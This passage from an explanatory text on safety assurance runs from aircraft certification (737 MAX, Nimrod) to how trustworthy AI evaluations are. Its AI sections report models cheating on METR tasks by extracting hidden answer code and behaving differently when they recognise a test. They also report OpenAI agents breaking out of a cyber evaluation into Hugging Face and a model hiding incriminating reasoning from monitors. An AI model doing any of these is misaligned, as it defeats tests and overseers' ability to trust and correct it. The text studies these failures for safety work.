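Nearly all of this is C. Making channel A ten times more reliable would lower the total only to about 1.01 × 10⁻⁵. The key assumption is that C accounts for every connection between the doubts about A and the doubts about B. (The chapter gives the claim limit per hour of operation and then adds it to probabilities per demand, so its example illustrates the formula but doesn't describe a real plant.)

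A probability of 10⁻³ that B is imperfect also seems optimistic. Fonseca and colleagues found bugs in all three verified systems they studied, though those were far more complicated than a good channel B would be. If B has a 1 in 10 chance of being imperfect, the total rises to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. Supporting that figure still takes much less testing than it would for a single channel, because testers only have to show that A fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. But the argument then depends more on B being simple and on the requirements that both channels share being correct.

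Burns and Littlewood argue that doubts about measured times are independent of doubts about calculated times, so their version needs less allowance for common causes. However, they assume the deadlines are right. If an aircraft needs a correction every 20 milliseconds to remain stable and the specification allows 50, both channels can meet every deadline and the aircraft can still crash.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

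In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. The aircraft had a software function called MCAS that could push the nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. On both flights, the one sensor MCAS was using gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

MCAS did what its designers had specified. Boeing's mistake was in what it assumed about pilots, according to a September 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board. Boeing's hazard assessment assumed that if MCAS acted when it shouldn't, the crew would quickly recognise the problem and counteract it with the controls or an existing emergency procedure. Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, which controls the aircraft's pitch, as MCAS would move it, but did not simulate the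 sensor fault that could cause this. On the accident flights, the bad sensor that triggered MCAS also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and set off airspeed and altitude alerts. The crews had to deal with all of this at once, and they did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic. A major failure condition is allowed to occur 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one, the software for it usually needs only level C, and a single failure is allowed to cause it. More rigorous verification of the MCAS code would have made no difference, but if Boeing had known how crews would react and had rated the condition catastrophic, it could not have let MCAS depend on one sensor.

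The safety board recommended that manufacturers consider how all the alerts a fault can trigger would affect pilots' response. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It directed the FAA to require that safety assessments of significant design changes use realistic pilot response times, and that manufacturers give the agency the data and assumptions behind the assessments. Before the MAX could fly passengers again, Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once each time the nose pitches too high, and airlines had to give pilots simulator training on it. In 2024, the FAA revised its main rule on system safety, largely to control failures that stay hidden until another failure occurs.

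These changes make it more likely that someone will notice a weak assumption about pilots, but the assumptions are still hard to test because a pilot in a simulator expects something to go wrong.

### Rules for trained components

Several established aviation checks do not work for neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain that engineers cannot trace an individual weight to a requirement, and that structural coverage becomes meaningless because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. A single test can therefore achieve 100 percent coverage, even if the network misreads every other image.

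EASA, the European regulator, wants developers to replace some of these checks with "learning assurance". They must show that they have found and corrected errors in the way the network learned, and that it works well enough on inputs it wasn't trained on. This includes defining the conditions the network will operate in, checking that the data represent them, and testing it on separate data. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that developers must also show that the network performs no worse on the aircraft's computers than on those used for training, and reconsider the evidence if the hardware or software platform changes. Szász and colleagues exploited this same gap between the analysed network and the deployed one.

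EASA has said it will at first accept only networks trained before use on labelled examples, and none at software levels A or B. As of late 2026, most of its framework is still a proposal. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, partly in response to the European Union's AI Act (EASA, 2026). AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) gave 2026 as the expected date.

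In June 2026, the agency also published a draft third edition of its technical guidance. According to EASA (2026), the new edition extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to operations where the human user may not be present.

European and American engineers are writing a joint standard for trained components, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Its first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the two bodies responsible for the standard, were aiming for June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page has since listed it as a draft due at the end of December 2026.

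Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA objects to the draft's emphasis on the development process instead of the deployed product. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for the trained network and show that the deployed system meets them. These could cover the likely size of its errors, its behavior outside its intended conditions, and its sensitivity to small changes in input. Jackson makes a similar argument about conventional software, but the argument is stronger for networks, because two that went through the same process can behave differently if their training data differ. However, a measured error rate is only as reliable as the test data, so the FAA will also need some process evidence to judge how the developers chose those data.

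The FAA has worked with Collins Aerospace on the company's neural network, which recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot and replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins chose a level D function, where a bad recommendation matters little because the pilot decides whether to follow it. The FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would show that the network complies with existing rules. This small project is a sensible start, but it gives little evidence of whether anyone could justify a network at level A.

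Carmakers already have their own document, ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles, published in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less international agreement than a full ISO standard. It supplements the existing standards on faults in vehicle electronics and on functions that prove inadequate even when nothing has broken, and it calls for developers to build a safety argument for the AI component.

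Aviation regulators may also start assigning failure rates to trained components, which they have refused to do for other software. Pai expects them to require this and gives the example of an emergency braking system for aircraft on the ground. The system uses a camera and a neural network to detect "no entry" signs at the edges of taxiways, and it warns the crew. Losing the warning counts as a minor failure condition, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. From this limit, the safety analysis allows 4 failures in 10,000 flights from signs the network misses. Pai halves that figure because an aircraft passes two such signs on an average flight.

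The network gets 12 images of each sign, and further software confirms the sign if the network detects it in enough of them, say six. If the network misses the sign in 12 percent of images, and the misses are independent, the system overlooks about 1.6 signs in 10,000, which is within the limit of 2. But the misses are unlikely to be independent, because the 12 images show the same sign in the same light, a fraction of a second apart. If one sign in 1,000 is so dirty that the network misses it in every image, the system overlooks at least 10 signs in 10,000, five times the limit.

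## What evaluations of large AI models show about the deployed system

A network that reads taxiway signs does one job, so engineers can at least list the conditions it will operate in. A large language model responds to almost any request, and companies build the same model into chat services, programming tools and robots. Developers learn what such a model can do and how safely it behaves mainly through evaluations, in which they give it a set of tasks and score the results. An evaluation runs the trained weights, but customers always use those weights as part of a larger system.

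### The configuration behind a score

A model runs only when other software, called the harness, sends it a prompt. The harness can also give the model tools, such as a web browser, and it controls how much of the model's earlier work to include in each prompt. An evaluation therefore tests one version of a model in one harness, with one group of settings, one set of tasks and one scoring rule. Changing any of these can change the score.

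Results on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark show how large the change can be. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying moves. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses and published both sets of scores on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and keeps only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off.

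| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The same model's scores ranged from 17.5 to 99.9 percent. Raising the reasoning effort from none to low halved the score in the Standard harness but made almost no difference in the other harness.

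OpenAI had already investigated the cause with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both features, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but its explanation is plausible. A person who forgot every plan after each move would also play badly, and OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view and keeps that reasoning in its own products.

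ARC Prize uses a minimal harness to compare different companies' models on equal terms, and it now publishes both kinds of score. Comparisons that mix the two are misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's coverage had compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison was 62.7 percent with 7.8 percent, which is still a very large improvement.

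Customers can't tell from either of Astra's scores how it will perform in their own software. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) considers products such as a help assistant in a system for running clinical trials. A new version of the model, an edited prompt or an update to the documents the model searches can change the assistant's answers even though the product's code stays the same, much as a configuration file changed the behaviour of CrowdStrike's software. Zhou therefore recommends repeating the tests after such changes and monitoring the assistant in use. The problem is worse in a robot or a car, where a model's output passes through planning and control software before anything moves. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's strong benchmark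 results don't establish that the integrated system behaves correctly or fails safely.

Evaluators can also configure a test wrongly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the tests and risks of its Astra model. Nineteen days after the model's release, OpenAI corrected the card's scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the original runs. Other differences from the deployed system are deliberate. OpenAI runs many of its safety tests without the extra safeguards in its products so that it can check the model's own behaviour. This normally makes the results more cautious, but the tested system still differs from the one customers use.

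### Tests that reject good answers and accept bad ones

Every score depends on a test oracle, and a reliable one is hard to write even for programming. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems reported in open-source Python projects. A model passes a problem if its changes to the code pass hidden tests, which mostly come from the project's original fix.

OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems. In February 2026 it audited 138 problems that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4 percent of the audited problems had serious faults. In one, the hidden tests import a function named get_annotation, which the problem description doesn't mention, so a programmer who solves the problem but gives the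 function another name fails the tests.

So about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the full set, are faulty. If nobody could pass them without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score about 84 percent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 percent, and progress had slowed, perhaps more because of the benchmark than the models.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI's auditors considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called edit_only, which the description didn't explicitly ask for, but the model's reasoning included the fact that a particular release of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then probed models from three companies and found that all of them could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems, so their training data must have included those problems. Faulty tests lowered the scores and memorization raised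 them, and nobody can work out the size of either effect from the total.

OpenAI recommended switching to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. In eight months, the share of its 731 public tasks that models passed had risen from 23.3 percent to 80.3 percent. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, while software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

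If that is right, a model that passes every sound task and no others scores 70 percent, so a score of 80.3 percent must include passes on at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of these tasks have tests too weak to detect an incomplete fix, which the engineers considered the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark. A model may have passed others by copying solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' histories.

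Both audits probably missed faults. The engineers reviewed only the 286 tasks that the filter had flagged. The earlier audit covered only problems that o3 tended to fail, and few of those would have tests that are too lenient.

### A model that outgrew the test

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, summarises a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can do. It pays skilled people to complete more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed in half its attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

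In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had evaluated in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the attempts in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
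|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, because the model hasn't done the task. But the model may have cheated on some tasks it could have done honestly, in which case this rule underestimates its ability. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating seems fairer, but it removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which matter most for such a capable model. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

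It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which gave no reason to think Sol was far ahead of other models. That seems reasonable, although a trend is least helpful for spotting a model that departs from it.

A 50 percent success rate is also far below what a safety-critical task requires. METR doesn't report a 99 percent time horizon, because doing so would require many more tasks and the result would be very sensitive to broken ones. By the 3/n bound, it takes about 300 runs without a failure to show that a model succeeds at least 99 percent of the time on a single kind of task. METR's whole evaluation has about 1,000 runs, spread across tasks of every length.

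### Models that recognise a test

A sound test of the right configuration can still give misleading results if the model behaves differently when it appears to be in a test. Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness".

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from evaluations and the rest from real use, and asked the models which were which. Their AUC, the measure also used for the sepsis model, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. The newest model did best within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. The results also depended on the test's own configuration, namely how the researchers worded the question and which model had produced the records.

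A model that can answer this question may never raise it unprompted, so developers also count how often a model mentions in its visible reasoning that it may be in a test. Li and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research, an evaluation company, which found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made such remarks in up to a third of its runs in tests for deceptive behaviour. They also cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. Anthropic reports significantly higher rates for Claude Sonnet 5 than for earlier models. For Mythos 5, Anthropic adds that the model does not always put this awareness into words, so counting remarks gives only a minimum. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge a model's alignment because the rate was so high that it could no longer rely on its own tests.

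The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) describes tests in which models received hazardous tasks for a robot. In cases where researchers could see the reasoning, models mentioned a possible test 19 percent of the time when they responded only once and 6 percent of the time when they controlled a simulated robot step by step. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24 percent of the cases with such a remark and 39 percent of those without. Two other models also acted unsafely less often when they made such a remark. These differences do not show that suspecting a test made the models more cautious, because an obviously dangerous task may both look more like a test and be easier to refuse. In one case, a model identified the situation as a test in its reasoning, guessed that the testers wanted the robot to pour the liquid,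 and went ahead.

Other studies have found small effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a comparison of 25 models in which only five showed a gap of more than 1 percent in how often they complied with requests, and another study in which remarks about being tested had little effect on behaviour. But Li and colleagues cite experiments in which strengthening or suppressing the internal signals associated with awareness of being tested shifted safety-relevant behaviour. Recognising a test can therefore change a model's behaviour, but the size of the effect varies between models. A small average effect doesn't rule out a large one on the few tasks where misbehaviour would do serious harm.

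If a model does behave differently when it recognises a test, much of the evidence can be lost. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure, which would normally put its failure probability below 0.3 percent. If it recognised 800 of them and behaved better in those, only the other 200 are evidence about ordinary use, and the limit rises to 1.5 percent. If it recognised all 1,000, the tests put no limit on its failure probability in ordinary use. This is the same problem as testing a program on every date but 29 February, with the added difficulty that the testers don't know which tests to discard.

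### Test environments that were not closed

When developers test whether a model can attack computer systems, they assume that it can reach only the systems they have set up for it. This assumption failed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI says the incident exposed vulnerabilities in how it ran training and evaluations. It has since isolated its training and evaluation systems more tightly and begun monitoring everything the models do in them, with staff on call who can stop a run.

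Unlike Hubble's faulty null corrector, a faulty test environment can directly harm outsiders, so engineers have to verify its isolation before the test begins. Li and colleagues also note that a model may behave badly because it detects that it is in a simulation, where its actions have no consequences. If the isolation has failed, those actions can have real consequences. Isolation may also make the test less realistic, because an environment with no connection to the outside may be easier to recognise as a test.

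OpenAI used the incident to design a new evaluation, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task that might lead it to go beyond the systems it has permission to touch. According to OpenAI, without the safeguards used in production, Sol exceeded its permission in 48 percent of cases and Astra in none. The improvement is too large to be chance unless there were very few trials. But zero failures in 100 trials would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 percent, and that limit applies outside the test only if Astra behaves the same way there. Transformer reports that Astra's reasoning mentioned evaluation much more often than Sol's. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added to its system card that the absence of failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings" and that people should read the results together with its findings on evaluation awareness.

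### Rare outputs among a billion requests

Suppose a model answers 100,000 test requests without giving a dangerous answer, and the requests are representative of real use. The 3/n bound puts the rate of dangerous answers below 3 in 100,000. At a billion requests a day, the service could still give nearly 30,000 dangerous answers daily. Lowering the limit to ten a day would take 300 million test requests without a dangerous answer, and people or software would have to judge every answer correctly.

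Testers therefore search for failures deliberately. OpenAI builds some of its safety tests from real conversations that its existing models handled badly, and uses other AI models to write prompts that try to defeat the safeguards. Such searches are the best way to find faults but, like the fuzzing of lean-zip, they don't yield a failure rate for ordinary use. If testers try 10,000 prompts and 40 defeat the safeguards, the success rate of their search is 0.4 percent. A more skilful team would get a higher figure, and real users may send such prompts every hour or never. OpenAI warns that the error rates on its hardest tests don't represent average use.

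The risk from deliberate attacks depends more on how many times an attacker can try than on what happens to the average user. Astra withstood 99.79 percent of automated attempts to mislead it with instructions hidden in material such as web pages, up from 96.23 percent for its predecessor. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 330 tries. The real number could be much lower because attackers learn from their failures. It could also be much higher if the remaining attempts are all variations on one idea that doesn't work. In another test, OpenAI gives attackers a fixed number of attempts to obtain harmful help and counts the model as successful only if it withstands all of them. This better measures what a persistent attacker could do, as long as real attackers are no more inventive than the ones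 in the test.

Testers can also learn something about rare failures in ordinary use from requests that almost fail. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, so testers can work out the probability of a particular dangerous answer without waiting for the model to give it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they do this for 10,000 representative requests:

| Probability of the dangerous answer | Requests above it | Share of all requests |
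|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |

Each time the probability goes up tenfold, the requests become ten times rarer. If the pattern continues, 1 request in 10 million has more than a 1 in 10 chance of producing the dangerous answer. A billion requests a day would include about 100 of these, which alone would produce more than ten dangerous answers. Testers who ran the 10,000 requests once would almost certainly have seen none.

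Hydrologists use similar reasoning to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. The forecast depends on the pattern continuing for three orders of magnitude past the last data point. Butler and Finelli's straight line depended on the same assumption, but over eleven orders of magnitude. The forecast also depends on the test requests being representative. A few users seeking the dangerous answer could send more of the worst requests in a day than the pattern predicts for a year. The calculation is simple only for an answer that testers can write down in advance. For something broader, such as any useful advice on carrying out an attack, testers have to generate many answers and judge them, so the oracle becomes a source of error again.

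### What evaluations can decide

Even with these problems, a success is much stronger evidence about a model's abilities than a failure. If a model breaks into a well-protected system without help, it has that ability in at least one configuration, even if it later fails in another harness. When a model fails, the harness may have held it back, as it did in the puzzle games. High scores need checking for cheating and memorised answers, but once those are ruled out, they are good grounds for taking precautions.

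OpenAI acted on this kind of evidence with Astra. Under its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level of cybersecurity capability if it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Before the release, OpenAI concluded that Astra might reach this level, so it encrypted the stored versions of the model and restricted access to them. It also required Astra models to pass alignment tests before its own staff could use them, and paused any work that didn't comply with the new rules. It later confirmed that Astra was its first model at the Critical level, and extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to customers' use of the model with tools.

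Favourable results on behaviour are harder to interpret. METR observed that Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and was reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported this. It warned that it might worry more if later models showed far fewer of these tendencies, because they might have learned to hide them. METR called this possibility "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation", since checking it requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. METR's own assessment also had limited independence, because OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on confidential information, although METR says that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions.

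Less than three months later, OpenAI reported results for Astra that fit this description. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. The tasks came from real work, so they are probably more representative than an artificial scenario. But OpenAI also found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its visible reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI's monitors read that reasoning, so Astra could have received fewer flags partly because the monitors missed more.

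Most of OpenAI's evidence that Astra can evade monitoring comes from tests in which the company told the model to try, and its other alignment tests point to a real improvement in behaviour. Better behaviour and evasion could both be part of the explanation. To find out how much each contributes, evaluators would have to plant known misbehaviour and measure how often the monitors catch it, or examine the model using methods that don't rely on what it writes.

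## Safety cases: combining incomplete evidence into one claim

Someone deciding whether to release an AI model or start up a reactor usually has several kinds of evidence, none of which settles the question by itself. In many safety-critical industries, engineers combine them in a safety case. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, the judge Haddon-Cave (2017) quotes a British defence standard that defines this as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. To build one, engineers state a claim and its setting, divide the claim into sub-claims, attach evidence to each, explain why the evidence supports it, and record the doubts that remain.

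### A small case for a reactor shutdown system

Suppose engineers want to claim that a reactor's software-based shutdown system fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000. The claim applies to one version of the software, running on the hardware installed at that plant and responding to a listed set of faults, such as a stopped coolant pump. If the operator later updates the software or switches to a different fuel, someone has to check whether the claim still holds.

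The engineers divide the claim into three sub-claims: the temperature and pressure limits in the specification are low enough to protect the fuel, the software orders a shutdown whenever a reading passes its limit, and the equipment carries out the order. Their evidence, invented for this example, is a test result, a proof and an operating history.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
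|---|---|---|
| 4,602 simulated demands without a failure | A failure probability below 1 in 1,000, with 99 percent confidence | Whether the simulated demands resemble real ones, and whether the test oracle noticed every failure |
| A machine-checked proof of the code | The software orders a shutdown for every set of readings that passes a limit | Whether the compiler and hardware behave as the proof assumes |
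| Ten years at another plant, with 12 real demands, all answered | The equipment works with real sensors, wiring and maintenance staff | Whether this plant uses it in the same way, and whether the other plant recorded every failure |

Each piece of evidence fills some of the gaps left by the others. The proof covers combinations of readings that the testers never tried. The tests ran the compiled program on real hardware, which the proof only assumes to be correct. The twelve demands by themselves show only that the failure probability is below about 22 percent, which is far too weak to support a figure of 1 in 1,000. But they are the only evidence from a working plant, where a technician might leave a sensor disconnected.

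None of the three shows that the limits in the specification are right. If the fuel is damaged at 340 °C but the specification sets the limit at 350 °C, the oracle will accept a shutdown at 350 °C as correct and the proof will confirm that it happens. The other plant may use a tougher fuel. The engineers need separate evidence for the limits, such as experiments on the fuel, and a good safety case makes it obvious if they have none.

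A shared assumption like this also reduces the value of a second argument. Suppose the tests and the proof would each be enough to justify the claim, and an assessor has a 5 percent doubt about each. If the doubts are unrelated, the chance that both arguments are wrong is 0.25 percent. If 2 of each 5 percentage points come from the same doubt about the limits, the chance is at least 2 percent, which is eight times as high.

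### The arithmetic of doubt

An assessor who has read the whole safety case for a plant's shutdown system might be 99 percent confident that the system fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000. Whoever calculates the risk of the entire plant needs a single number for the shutdown system, and that number has to account for the remaining 1 percent of doubt. During the licensing of Sizewell B, some people seem to have reasoned that if they were fairly confident of 1 failure in 10,000 demands, they could treat the weaker claim of 1 in 1,000 as certain. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) works out when this is justified.

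Let y be the failure probability in the assessor's claim and x the assessor's doubt, so that the assessor is confident to degree 1 − x that the true probability is no higher than y. The chance of failure on the next demand is the average of all the failure probabilities that the assessor thinks possible, weighted by how likely each one is. The assessor hasn't said how they are distributed, so take the worst case. If the claim is true, the failure probability is exactly y, and if it is false, the system fails every time. The average is then

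(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

If y is 1 in 10,000, this comes to 1 in 1,000 only if x is about 0.0009. The assessor therefore has to be 99.91 percent confident of the stronger claim before treating the weaker one as certain.

The result can never be smaller than x, however strong the claim. For an assessor who is 99 percent confident, the worst case hardly changes as the claim improves:

| Claimed failure probability | Worst-case chance of failure on the next demand |
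|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01099 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01010 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01001 |
| Zero | 0.01000 |

This is why unchecked assumptions account for most of the doubt in strong claims. In the reactor example, 4,602 clean tests leave 1 percent doubt about whether the failure probability is low enough. If there is also a 2 percent chance that the oracle was so wrong that the tests were worthless, the total doubt is about 3 percent and the worst-case chance of failure is 0.031. Ten times as many tests would make the first doubt negligible, but the worst case would only drop to 0.021, because the doubt about the oracle stays the same. Extra time is therefore better spent checking the oracle. For a target of one failure in a billion, the total doubt would have to be below one in a billion, and nobody can be that sure a test rig was wired correctly.

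Bishop and colleagues consider the formula too pessimistic to be much use in practice when the assessor has only a prior belief. It assumes that if the claim is false, the system always fails, and a single success rules that out. They therefore use conservative Bayesian inference to recalculate the worst case after some failure-free demands. An assessor who starts 99 percent confident that the failure probability is at most 0.0005 has a worst-case failure probability of 0.0105. After only 50 demands without a failure, this drops to 0.00057, because a system bad enough to raise this figure much would probably have failed by then.

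The worst case never falls below 0.0005, however many successes follow, because the calculation assumes that a good system only just meets the claim. Most experts would find this limit too cautious after a million successes. The limit disappears if the assessor assigns some probability to the system having no faults, which may be reasonable for a very simple system.

So the formula gives too much weight to doubts that testing can remove, such as the worry that the system is much worse than claimed. But the 50 demands help only if the oracle is perfect and the demands represent real use. If the assessor doubts the oracle, 50 apparent successes do little to reduce that doubt, and the original formula is more accurate.

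Bishop and colleagues observed that standards gave little guidance on how confident an assessor should be. IEC 61508 sets failure probabilities for different levels of safety but doesn't specify the confidence needed to claim one. Somebody in a British government study group's discussions proposed adding a rule that assessors should be "as confident as reasonably practicable", but nobody had adopted the rule when Bishop and colleagues wrote their paper.

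### The Nimrod safety case

An RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed during mid-air refuelling and reached a hot-air duct in a part of the fuselage with no fire suppression system. The pipes there could reach 400 degrees. Engineers had finished a safety case for the aircraft about 18 months earlier. It had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official inquiry, as quoted in the London Review of Books.

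Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in the executive summary of *The Nimrod Review* (2009), reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote most of the safety case, a Ministry of Defence team completed it, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. BAE left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified", but gave the ministry's team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the work. The fire hazard from the duct was both open and unclassified. The ministry's team later rated that hazard "tolerable", and QinetiQ approved BAE's work without having read any of its reports.

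Haddon-Cave found that behind all this was a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case became paperwork to confirm what everyone already believed. But the aircraft had changed. The manufacturer had extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and fitted permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989, and from the late 1990s the RAF flew the ageing aircraft much harder. There had also been warnings, including fuel leaks on Nimrods in the 1970s and 1980s and a hot-air duct that burst on another Nimrod in November 2004.

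Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. His judgement is convincing, even allowing for hindsight, because the method had already put the hazard on BAE's list. Nobody then assessed it properly, and the ministry's team treated a risk of unknown size as if it were close to zero.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces to keep the method but rename the documents "risk cases", so that writers would start from what could go wrong. He recommended that the forces write them in-house and keep them short, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Few people at the Nimrod's base had known that its safety case existed. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, advised against reconstructing the safety case that an old aircraft's designers should have written decades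 earlier. They thought engineers should look for hazards in the aircraft as it is now and argue that they have controlled the risks, rather than that the system is safe.

Kelly also warned that a safety case needs someone with the skill to challenge its assumptions, as well as someone to write it. Engineers often draw the argument as a chart in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Haddon-Cave had seen charts several yards long. Kelly and his colleague Ibrahim Habli cautioned that these charts can create an "illusion of truth", because a box backed by weak evidence looks much like any other.

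The British nuclear industry's safety principles already require independent checks. As Bishop and colleagues describe them, a team independent of the suppliers must examine the finished software and how it was produced, and someone independent must assess the whole test programme. If these checks find a weakness in how the software was developed, the licensee must compensate with measures aimed at that weakness.

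There is little evidence that such remedies prevent accidents. Haddon-Cave supports them with the history of the Nimrod and the experience of witnesses and other experts, not with a comparison of accident rates. One witness, a railway inspector, told Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash from personal experience that having outside consultants write safety cases was "completely ineffective". Comparing accident rates would be hard because fatal accidents are so rare that it could take decades to see a difference.

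Criticism alone doesn't help much. Cullen's 2001 report described safety cases as bureaucratic, written to satisfy regulations, and audited for their process instead of their substance. BAE began work on the Nimrod safety case that year and repeated most of these mistakes.

Independent review isn't enough either, as the Nimrod shows, since it had an independent adviser. Suppose a safety case has a 5 percent chance of containing a fatal gap, and a reviewer who reads the reports finds half of all such gaps. If the reviewer finds nothing, the chance of a gap falls to about 2.6 percent, though it stays at 5 percent if the reviewer hasn't read the reports. Even 2.6 percent, while a useful improvement, is far too high for a strong claim.

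The evidence for deliberately searching for faults is better. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in verified systems whose developers had good reason to trust them, and an AI model with a set of fuzzers found further bugs in lean-zip within a day. Outsiders who try to prove a system wrong can therefore find real faults, although nobody has measured how many accidents this prevents. How people respond to evidence of a fault also matters. Perkin-Elmer's staff had two measurements showing that Hubble's mirror was wrong, and they explained both away.

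### Safety cases for training AI models

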